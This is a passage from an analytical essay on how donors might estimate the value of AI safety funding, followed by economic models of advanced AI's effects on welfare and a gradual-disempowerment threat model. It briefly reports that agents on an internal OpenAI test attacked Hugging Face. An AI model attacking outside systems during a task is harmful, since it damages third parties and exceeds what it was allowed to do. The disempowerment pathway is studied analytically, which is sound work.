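The optimist calculates 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the sceptic 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00000005. Their answers to each question differ by at most a factor of ten, but these differences multiply, so their final estimates differ by a factor of 2,000.

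Suppose the institute costs $10 million and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The optimist expects the money to save 800,000 lives at $12.50 each, and the sceptic expects it to save 400 at $25,000 each. GiveWell, which recommends mainly health charities, estimates that its best ones save a life for very roughly $5,000. The institute is therefore far more cost-effective than those charities on the optimist's estimate, but clearly less so on the sceptic's.

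A donor who finds both views equally plausible would average the two reductions and get about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of that comes from the optimist's figure, so such an average depends mostly on the most optimistic view the donor takes seriously.

The formula also leaves out harm. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the institute's work raises the risk by 1 in 1,000 by speeding up AI development. The expected harm is 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the optimist's estimated benefit but 200 times the sceptic's, so on the sceptic's figures the institute increases the risk overall.

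An institute's harm need not shrink by the same factor of 2,000 as its benefit, because a company can ignore the institute's safety advice and still use its discoveries to build a stronger model. The sceptic might answer that an institute too weak to help is also too weak to do much damage. If the harm did shrink by the same factor, it would again cancel only a tenth of the benefit.

### Published attempts

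In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), the video maker Michaël Trazzi asked whether anyone had published estimates of how much donations to AI safety charities reduce extinction risk, such as a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for $10 million. Nobody could point him to one. But people have published estimates of other quantities that they hoped would be related to risk.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to assess groups concerned with the far future. For each group, he listed the questions that a numerical estimate of its impact would have to answer, then gave tentative answers based on whatever evidence he could find. He did not produce a figure for any group's impact. He read the congressional testimony of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and found it thoughtful. He could not tell whether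 it had changed any policy, so he gave weight to Open Philanthropy's decision to keep funding the group. At Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he counted about five researchers whose aims matched his own, four he was unsure of and fourteen he considered unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective".

Sempere's most useful result came from rerunning a model built by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a similar disaster. The Alliance had estimated a 95 per cent chance that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere kept the model's structure, put in his own guesses and got about 50 per cent. Anders Sandberg of FHI had used the same model and got nearly 100 per cent. Comparing the results did not settle the question, but it showed which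 inputs the three parties disagreed about. Sempere also checked two of his own earlier reviews and found significant mistakes in both, including on at least three of the ten forum posts assessed in one of them.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned a more elaborate model to compare programmes that draw people into safety research. The model measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less. In the Center's analysis of programmes for professionals, a professor counts as ten scientists, an engineer counts as a tenth of one, and work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) has ten times the weight of work on adversarial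 robustness.

The benefit of a programme is the number of these years with it, minus the number without it:

| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years gained | Years gained per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a leading conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
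| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying one talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Atlas Fellowship for younger students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

On these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as a scientist. The party costs only about $15 a guest, and the model assumes that each guest's research shifts very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. Nobody had observed this shift, and because it accounts for all of the party's benefit in the model, halving it would halve the estimated cost-effectiveness. The Center did not conclude that it should stop running workshops and prizes, partly because social events are hard to expand. The fellowship scored low partly because it had aims other than technical safety research, which the model did not count.

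The ranking also depends on how the model values early work. The model assumes that research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, so a year of work now is worth about six years of work done eight years from now. If research instead became 20 per cent more valuable with each year of delay, a year of work now would be worth less than a quarter of a year of work done eight years from now. Changing this rate can reverse the ranking of student and professional programmes.

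The Center considered converting research years into existential risk but decided that this would require strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. Its unit also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. A donor can use this unit to help choose between two training programmes, but a donor who used it to compare a training programme with a campaign for a new law would always choose the training programme.

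Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made an estimate for Manifund, which funds some of the video makers they assessed. They started with videos because viewing figures are easy to collect. Their formula was:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × clarity of message × agreement with the donor's message

They divided the result by the cost, including the value of unpaid time. Good channels delivered about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube. This comparison favors the channels because their minutes are adjusted and the others are not. Abramovitch gave the best-known channel, Robert Miles's, an audience weight of 12 after asking about 50 people which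 AI safety video makers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

Trazzi, whose short videos had scored 18, replied that Abramovitch and Austin had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of about ten and overstated his costs. With his figures, the score was 389. Abramovitch defended counting Trazzi's unpaid weeks and thought the true cost was $26,000, not the $8,000 Trazzi claimed. Using Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost gives about 120. Trazzi also thought his videos deserved roughly ten times the quality weight, which would multiply any of these scores by ten. The estimate was therefore uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred, even though Trazzi could supply his own records. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether watching a video lowers existential risk.

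### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, told Trazzi that nobody could estimate reductions in extinction risk with anything close to the rigour of GiveWell, which can rely on medical trials. An analyst would have to invent inputs that readers would disagree about, and different inputs would change the results radically.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast. She mentioned a health study that took eight years from start to publication, and in that time lines of AI safety research can become popular and then be abandoned. An organisation that works closely with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. Comparing safety groups with health charities also requires a view on how much future people matter, which no trial can provide. She also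 thought few small or medium donors would use the estimates, so producing them might not be worth the effort.

Manifund's Austin said public estimates are rare partly because the field is small and close-knit. People share opinions about organisations by word of mouth, and critics have to keep meeting the people they criticise. He also said large funders have little to gain by publishing their analyses, since they will have money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to complaints. He wanted more public estimates, but by April 2026 Manifund had published only the one on videos and had no others planned.

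Dickens still thought people should make rough estimates more often, and the examples above give some support to this. The sceptic and the optimist can see from their table that they disagree more about the size of the risk and the value of the research than about uptake. Refining the uptake figure could remove at most a factor of four from their 2,000-fold disagreement. The Center for AI Safety defended its model on similar grounds, as a way to find out which assumptions a decision depends on and what would be worth learning next.

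Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested a more modest approach, in which an analyst would estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions, such as advanced AI arriving within five years through current methods. Donors would then use the estimate whose assumptions matched their own beliefs. This avoids pretending that people agree on the largest questions, although the analyst would still have to guess most of the numbers.

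### How large funders decide

Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. One of its staff told Trazzi that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but it does not publish a ranking. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* found only three AI grants featured on Longview's website in 2025, too few for an outsider to work out how it chooses. Open Philanthropy's reasons were also hard to find. It turned down a funding request from the Center for AI Policy, whose director said he did not know what criteria it used. He had an obvious grievance, but Open Philanthropy could have answered him easily if it had published a clear standard.

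The essay's author spent about 20 hours reviewing public information on a field of more than 50 organisations and listed 13 nonprofits working on technical safety for superintelligent systems. Six were openly seeking donations, but the information was not enough for the author to rank them.

Without published reasons, small donors try to learn from the grants. If Open Philanthropy has not funded a group, they suspect that something is wrong with it, as Larks did when he gave up his annual reviews. But the group may not have applied, or may be too new. Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus, a technical research group, several months after Manifund had helped it start. Donors can also read too much into a large funder's support, as Sempere's assessment of the Washington think tank shows. When assessors rely on that funder's judgement, several favourable opinions may all come from one decision whose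 reasons nobody outside the funder has seen.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists groups that it thinks could spend further donations well, and in 2025 it offered to match gifts to some of them, including up to $1.3 million for MIRI. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens trusts the fund more than other grant-makers. He still does his own research, which few donors have time to do, because he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse.

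### Forecasting uptake

In August 2026, an employee of FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, described a different approach, in which the tool assessed 18 AI safety proposals seeking funding at the end of July. For each, it forecast whether a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work by the end of 2028. Passing citations and social media attention did not count.

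The tool made each forecast three times, assuming that the donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. The zero-funding forecast allows for other donors stepping in. The difference between the zero-funding and full-funding forecasts is meant to show the effect of the donor's money. This comparison is better than asking how often well-funded projects succeed, because donors tend to pick projects that would have succeeded anyway.

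The table lists ten of the 18 proposals. FutureSearch did not calculate the last column, which divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Outcome | Request | Chance with $0 | Chance with full sum | Gain per $100,000, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaigns | $1m | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 |
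| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its method for proving how a model was trained | $2.47m | 11% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Transluce | Two developers or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
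| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its research | $2.9m | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |

ControlAI gained the most in absolute terms, but AI Safety Camp gained the most per dollar because it sought only $50,000. Neither comparison ranks the organizations by merit, because signatures from 250 parliamentarians and two adopted research outputs are different achievements, and FutureSearch warns that they may differ in impact.

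The forecasts also depend on whether outsiders credit an institute's work publicly. According to FutureSearch's explanations, many developers and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately but rarely name them in official reports. As with citations, fixes made privately don't count in the forecasts. The Timaeus entry shows why a donor should read more than the table. Its proposal dated from 2024, and the group had since merged into Resolution, a much larger and well-funded organisation, so the request no longer described a separate institute that needed funds.

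FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that all 54 forecasts together cost $57. A donor could therefore afford to run them on every applicant. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code. The agent estimated that the GPAI Policy Lab had a 28 per cent chance of success without the donation, while FutureSearch's tool estimated 11 per cent. This difference of 17 percentage points is larger than the 16 points that the $2.47 million donation was supposed to add. The agent had found evidence the tool missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law. The agent did worse on ControlAI because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters, whereas FutureSearch's tool checked how many met the criteria.

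FutureSearch says its tool beats all leading general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody can check these forecasts until the end of 2028, and even then only one for each proposal. If a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million, for example, nobody will see how many signatures it would have gathered without the money. A group of donors could learn more by choosing at random among proposals they considered equally good, then comparing the funded ones with the unfunded ones. With only 18 proposals, though, chance would explain much of the difference.

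Even with a perfect forecast of uptake, most of the estimate would be guesswork. If a donation raises the chance of uptake by 10 percentage points, the optimist would estimate that it reduces existential risk by 1 in 20,000, while the sceptic would estimate 1 in 10 million.

### Advocacy or research

Before choosing an institute, a donor may have to decide whether to fund research at all. In a 2025 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens argues that money would do more good in advocacy, meaning work to persuade officials and the public or to draft laws, mainly because advocacy is more neglected. An estimate based on LinkedIn profiles put the number of AI governance researchers at three for every advocate. Dickens believes that technical research receives much more money than either governance research or advocacy, though he did not seriously try to measure this. He also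 argues that research takes a long time to have an effect, while advanced AI may arrive within a few years, and that people already know enough to begin writing useful laws.

Dickens considers the objection that regulation could delay the medical and other benefits of AI, but he thinks the harm from a delay would be small compared with extinction if future generations count. Regulation might also be politically impossible, but he replies that the public favours it and that California's SB 1047 failed only because of a veto. He accepts that advocacy has backfired, because talk of how important AI would be encouraged people to build it, and he wants advocates to emphasise the danger instead. He found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and reasons that milder advocacy is unlikely to do worse, though he has no direct evidence for that. He does not answer in detail the worry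 that rules in one country would slow careful developers without affecting reckless ones elsewhere.

He is not confident that advocacy will succeed. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he supports a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, but he does not expect the plan to work. He thinks every other plan is worse, though he says he has no strong argument for this.

The argument for funding advocates because they are neglected is weaker than the three-to-one ratio of governance researchers to advocates suggests. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the number of advocates is worth as much as doubling the number of governance researchers, one more advocate adds three times as much as one more researcher. But if doubling the researchers is worth more than three times as much as doubling the advocates, one more researcher adds more. The ratio does not cover technical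 researchers.

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* gives reasons to keep funding technical work. A law may not survive a change of government, whereas a safety technique that works will still work afterwards. A law may also fail against much more capable models or if AI advances very suddenly. Some research may help advocates of a pause, because governments could be more willing to agree to one if there were a concrete plan for using it. Dickens's advice is hard to fault for a donor who expects advanced AI within three years and sees a bill close to passing. A donor who expects advanced AI in twenty years, or who thinks officials would ask questions that nobody can yet answer, has good reason to fund research.

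### Tiny probabilities of vast benefits

Some critics object to this whole method because it makes even a very doubtful project look better than any health charity. Nick Bostrom has argued that the future could hold at least 10 million billion human lives. Multiplying that by the sceptic's 1 in 20 million gives the institute an expected 500 million lives saved.

Holden Karnofsky attacked this kind of reasoning in 2011, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that a donor should combine an estimate with what they already believe about how much good charities usually do, and should give the estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. As an illustration, let the donor's prior belief follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let an estimate of *X* have a standard error as large as *X* itself. Then:

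adjusted estimate = *X* / (1 + *X*²)

Suppose a donor's prior for a grant's cost-effectiveness is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation equal to the estimate itself. After combining the prior with the estimate, the donor should expect a value of 0.5 if the estimate is 1, about 0.1 if it is 10, and about 0.001 if it is 1,000. Under these assumptions, the donor should expect less as the estimate rises above 1.

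The result depends on the bell curve, which treats extremely effective projects as almost impossible before any evidence about them is considered. If a few projects really do thousands of times more good than the typical one, as Karnofsky's later "hits-based" giving assumes, a large estimate is more credible. It also matters why a probability is small. The optimist's 1 in 10,000 starts from a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it is small largely because many people and several uncertain steps contribute to the result, not because the danger is far-fetched. One voter likewise has only a tiny chance of deciding a close election. Karnofsky's warning applies most strongly to a donor who thinks the whole danger very unlikely and gives only because the imagined future is so large.

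### The value of one safer century

David Thorstad, a philosopher, questions whether the benefit is so vast. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who think existential risk is high should expect a short future. Suppose that every century carries the same risk *r*, and that each century people survive is worth *v*. An institute cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries alone. The expected value of surviving this century and whatever follows is *v*/*r*, so:

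gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

If every century is equally dangerous, removing a tenth of this century's existential risk is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50. Removing all of it is worth only one century, because the risk in later centuries remains.

People who work on existential risk generally argue that this century is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall if humanity gets through it. If each later century carries a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the expected future after this one is about 10,000 centuries long, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100 of them. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good reason to expect the risk to fall that far and stay there. A well-aligned AI might keep it that low by guarding against other dangers, but the estimate would then depend on that guess too.

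A donor can also accept Thorstad's argument and still give. The optimist's institute removes a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, which is worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for each person. With 8 billion people, that comes to 800 million years of life for $10 million. Thorstad's argument refutes the claim that any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs everything else, but it does not show that the optimist's institute is a poor use of money.

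### Effects of unknown sign

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, raised a harder problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Every action has consequences nobody can foresee. Often a person has no more reason to expect these to be good than bad, so can ignore them. In cases Greaves calls complex, a person has specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh those reasons against each other.

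Safety research can easily be a complex case because of capability spillover. Suppose the optimist's institute, with its benefit of 1 in 10,000, also has some chance of raising the risk by 1 in 1,000, and the donor can say only that this chance is between 0 and 20 per cent. The expected net effect could range from a reduction of 1 in 10,000 to an increase of 1 in 10,000. Choosing the midpoint of 10 per cent would make it exactly zero, but the donor has no evidence for that figure either.

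One reply is that the problem also affects health charities. Saving a child's life changes the size, economies and politics of later populations, so a donor who moves money from AI safety to malaria nets does not escape it. Greaves has suggested that one reasonable response is to look for work aimed directly at the far future, in the hope that its most important effects are easier to predict.

Donors can also choose projects with fewer ways to do harm. A private report of a weakness in a company's safeguards gives competitors much less help in building a stronger model than a published training method that makes models more useful. If tests of the method on several models found no gain in capability, the donor could lower the top of the range from 20 per cent to below 10 per cent, and the institute's expected effect would be beneficial across the whole range.

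## Models of advanced AI and long-run human welfare

Forecasts that assume advanced AI causes no sudden catastrophe range from people living 1,400 years to most people being unable to earn enough to eat. The forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do and also about what counts as a benefit.

### What counts as a better life

Economists usually measure welfare by income or consumption, because governments already collect the figures. Health researchers count years of life, giving less weight to years in poor health. Psychologists ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, typically from 0 to 10. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for autonomy, which covers people's control over their own lives and their say in how society works.

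These measures can conflict. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its affairs, and the system provides free medicine, a generous income and good advice. The residents live longer than their grandparents, have more money and report being happier, but they can no longer change how the town works. People would call this a success or a disaster depending on whether they care more about health and comfort or about self-government.

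The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. If ten people have equal incomes, and AI multiplies one person's income by ten but cuts the others' by a tenth, average income rises by 81 per cent even though nine of the ten are worse off. Generations can also have conflicting interests. An 80-year-old benefits from a cure for ageing only if it arrives soon, while people born in 2150 have more reason to want a safe transition to advanced AI, even if it comes late.

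### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Charles Jones, whose later work asks how much to spend on reducing the danger, first asked how much danger is worth accepting. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* for each year that society uses it, and each year also carries a chance *δ* of killing everybody. Another year is worth having as long as:

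*g* > *δ* × *v*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent, the gain is 10 per cent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6 per cent, so society should go ahead. But *v* rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. When *v* reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

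How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare (a logarithmic curve), *v* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Jones also tries a steeper curve, on which doubling someone's income makes their next dollar worth a quarter as much. Welfare then has a ceiling, and a person with average US consumption is already six sevenths of the way to it. On this curve, society should use AI for only four and a half years, gaining 57 per cent in consumption and accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

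Jones says that he made up the risk figures, and the result depends heavily on them. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss exceeds the gain from the start on either curve, so society should not use the technology at all.

Safety research can therefore make extinction more likely while raising expected welfare. If the logarithmic curve is right and an institute halves the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1, a society that follows Jones's rule would go from never using AI to using it for 40 years. Its chance of extinction would rise from zero to a third, and its expected welfare would rise by about 12 per cent. Whether an assessor called the institute harmful or useful would depend on whether they looked only at existential risk or only at expected welfare.

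Jones's second model adds longer lives. Society now faces the extinction risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people can expect to live for 100 years. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting:

| How quickly extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
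|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (the curve with a ceiling, as above) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

On the curves with a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but a doubled lifespan justifies a risk of more than a quarter, because extra years of life do not lose value in the model as extra dollars do. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and starts with a death rate of 1 per cent, so a person's future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate doubles lifespan and raises that value to about 67. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth about as much as a certain 50, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to 25 per cent.

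Giving future generations more weight in the model does not always lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, since all those future people would live longer too. Part of this effect comes from counting a larger population as better. In Jones's simplest example, a fixed number of babies are born each year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. People who see no value in a larger population for its own sake need not accept that result.

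The risk that people should accept also depends on how much they consume. On the steeper curve, the highest yearly risk worth accepting for 10 per cent growth is 4 per cent for someone with half the average US consumption, 1.7 per cent for someone on the average and 0.8 per cent for someone with twice the average. These limits assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but poor people benefit only if the growth reaches them. In the example of the ten people, where growth is unequal, total welfare rises on the logarithmic curve but falls slightly on the steeper one.

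Jones leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to cover pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the better choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. As he notes, many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than the levels in his table.

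### The hope of much longer lives

The optimists' case rests largely on medicine, because welfare depends so much on health. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen in the five to ten years after companies build AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still expects progress to take time, because cells grow at their own pace, experiments have to follow one another and people are slow to change their habits.

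Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and better microscopes, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that roughly one of them appears each year. The same few scientists often make several of them, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is the bottleneck, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He expects an end to most cancer, cures for most mental illness, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years.

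He is less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income per head would rise from about $2,000 to only about $5,000 in five years, but to $12,400 in ten, close to China's today. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance cheaper. He thinks people would find meaning in friendship and difficult hobbies, but concedes that in the long run AI may become so good and so cheap that human labour loses its economic value.

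Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such predictions from AI companies can sound like propaganda. The weakest step in his argument is from faster discovery to longer life. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mainly because fewer children died, and slowing aging is a different problem. He also admits that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

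Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, goes further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the launch of superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would lengthen the average life as long as:

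(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life of ordinary quality, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should launch at a risk of 97 per cent, because waiting may make it safer. Each year of delay costs the lives of those who die in the meantime, so he looks for the date when further safety work stops being worth that cost. The risk at that date is:

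acceptable risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This formula gives the following waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
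| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. If the initial risk were 50 per cent, an institute that raised the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year would bring the best launch date forward by more than five years and cut the risk at launch from 19 to 3 per cent. In this model, better safety research benefits both people who fear AI and people who want it soon.

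Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Old, sick and poor people should generally want earlier deployment than healthy, comfortable people. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into military projects or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

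Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse this as the correct view all things considered. Someone who also counts future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss and would usually wait longer. Another weakness is the comparison of launching superintelligence to surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including those who would rather live out their 40 years. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

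### The case for modest effects

Jones and Bostrom ask what follows if AI transforms the economy or medicine. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that it will do so soon. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain from two quantities:

rise in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI saved 15 per cent of the cost of tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75 per cent. Daron Acemoglu's estimate is close to that. His draft abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the rise at no more than 0.71 per cent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as an extra 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over a decade, about half of what the US economy usually grows in a single year.

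Acemoglu thinks even this may be too generous, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas many others depend on context and have no objective measure of success. In the 2026 experiments with automated researchers, the agents likewise did well when they could score each attempt and badly on open research questions. But the experiments also suggest that more tasks are easy for AI to learn than it seemed in 2024, including finding new training methods, which is hard for most people.

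If AI affected three times as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed and saved twice as much on each, productivity would rise by about 4 per cent over ten years. That is less than half a per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent growth in Jones's example. Growth on that scale would require AI to speed up invention, which Acemoglu's formula is not designed to measure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists four ways AI can raise productivity within his framework, but his estimate covers only two of them, automation and help for workers on the tasks they keep.

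The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, which could have a large impact without being a separate species. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and the spread of those products. A new language model is an invention that a company still has to turn into a useful product, such as a code editor. Customers then have to learn to use the product and reorganise their work. A model's high scores do not show that any of this has happened.

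The agents' failure on open research questions supports them on that last point, but Kapoor helped run that experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. Other events of 2026 count against the idea that slow adoption gives society time to prepare. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal OpenAI test, so the harm came before there was any product to adopt. An AI company can also use automated researchers on its own models without waiting for the rest of the economy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology can be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

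AI could harm people even if it has only a modest effect on output. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He also points out that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may add to GDP while making society worse off. If he is right about the size of AI's effects, an institute that prepares for superintelligence has little to prevent in the next ten years, and one that studies manipulation or unequal gains may do more for human welfare.

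### How people could lose influence in a growing economy

People could also lose out from AI that works as intended and never attacks anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could decline through many small decisions until nobody can restore it. They build on earlier economic research into single parts of society, including a 2018 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

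The process could look harmless for years because wages may rise before they fall. If making a chair takes ten one-hour tasks, a worker makes a tenth of a chair per hour. If AI then takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, the worker finishes a whole chair every hour, and the hourly wage could rise tenfold. But once a machine can do the tenth task for a fiftieth of the price of a chair, no employer will pay a person more than that to do it. The wage then falls to a fifth of its level before AI, even though chairs are more plentiful than ever. If some tasks always remain beyond the machines, wages need not collapse. Amodei's optimism about the near future and his worry about the long run correspond to the rise and fall of wages in this example.

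Lower wages could then weaken people's hold on politics:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same or lose customers.
2. Output grows, but more of the income goes to the owners of AI systems and computers.
3. The government collects more of its tax from those owners and less from workers, so it has more reason to please the owners.
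4. AI takes over the work of clerks, police and soldiers. A strike or a mass refusal to serve no longer stops anything.
5. The owners use their money, and AI's skill at persuasion, to shape laws and public opinion. New rules make it easier to replace more people.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers earn 60. Twenty years later it produces 400, and workers earn a tenth of that, or 40, a third less than before. If the government taxes all income at 30 per cent, the share of its revenue that workers supply falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. If it gave them half of its revenue, their after-tax income would be 88 units, up from 42 twenty years earlier, but most of it would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

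If the government stopped paying, the result could be much worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. No single company or system would have caused this, so testing models before release would not prevent it. Much of the protection would have to come after release, from how society adopts AI and supports people's needs.

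Critics can challenge several of these steps. Many workers own shares through their pensions, and voters outnumber the owners of AI companies, so a democracy could spread ownership or guarantee an income before workers lost their bargaining power. This would work only if people acted in time and officials continued to obey election results. Critics can also argue that people can always earn something by doing whatever AI does least well. But the wage for that work might not cover rent or food if machines' demand for land and energy drove up prices.

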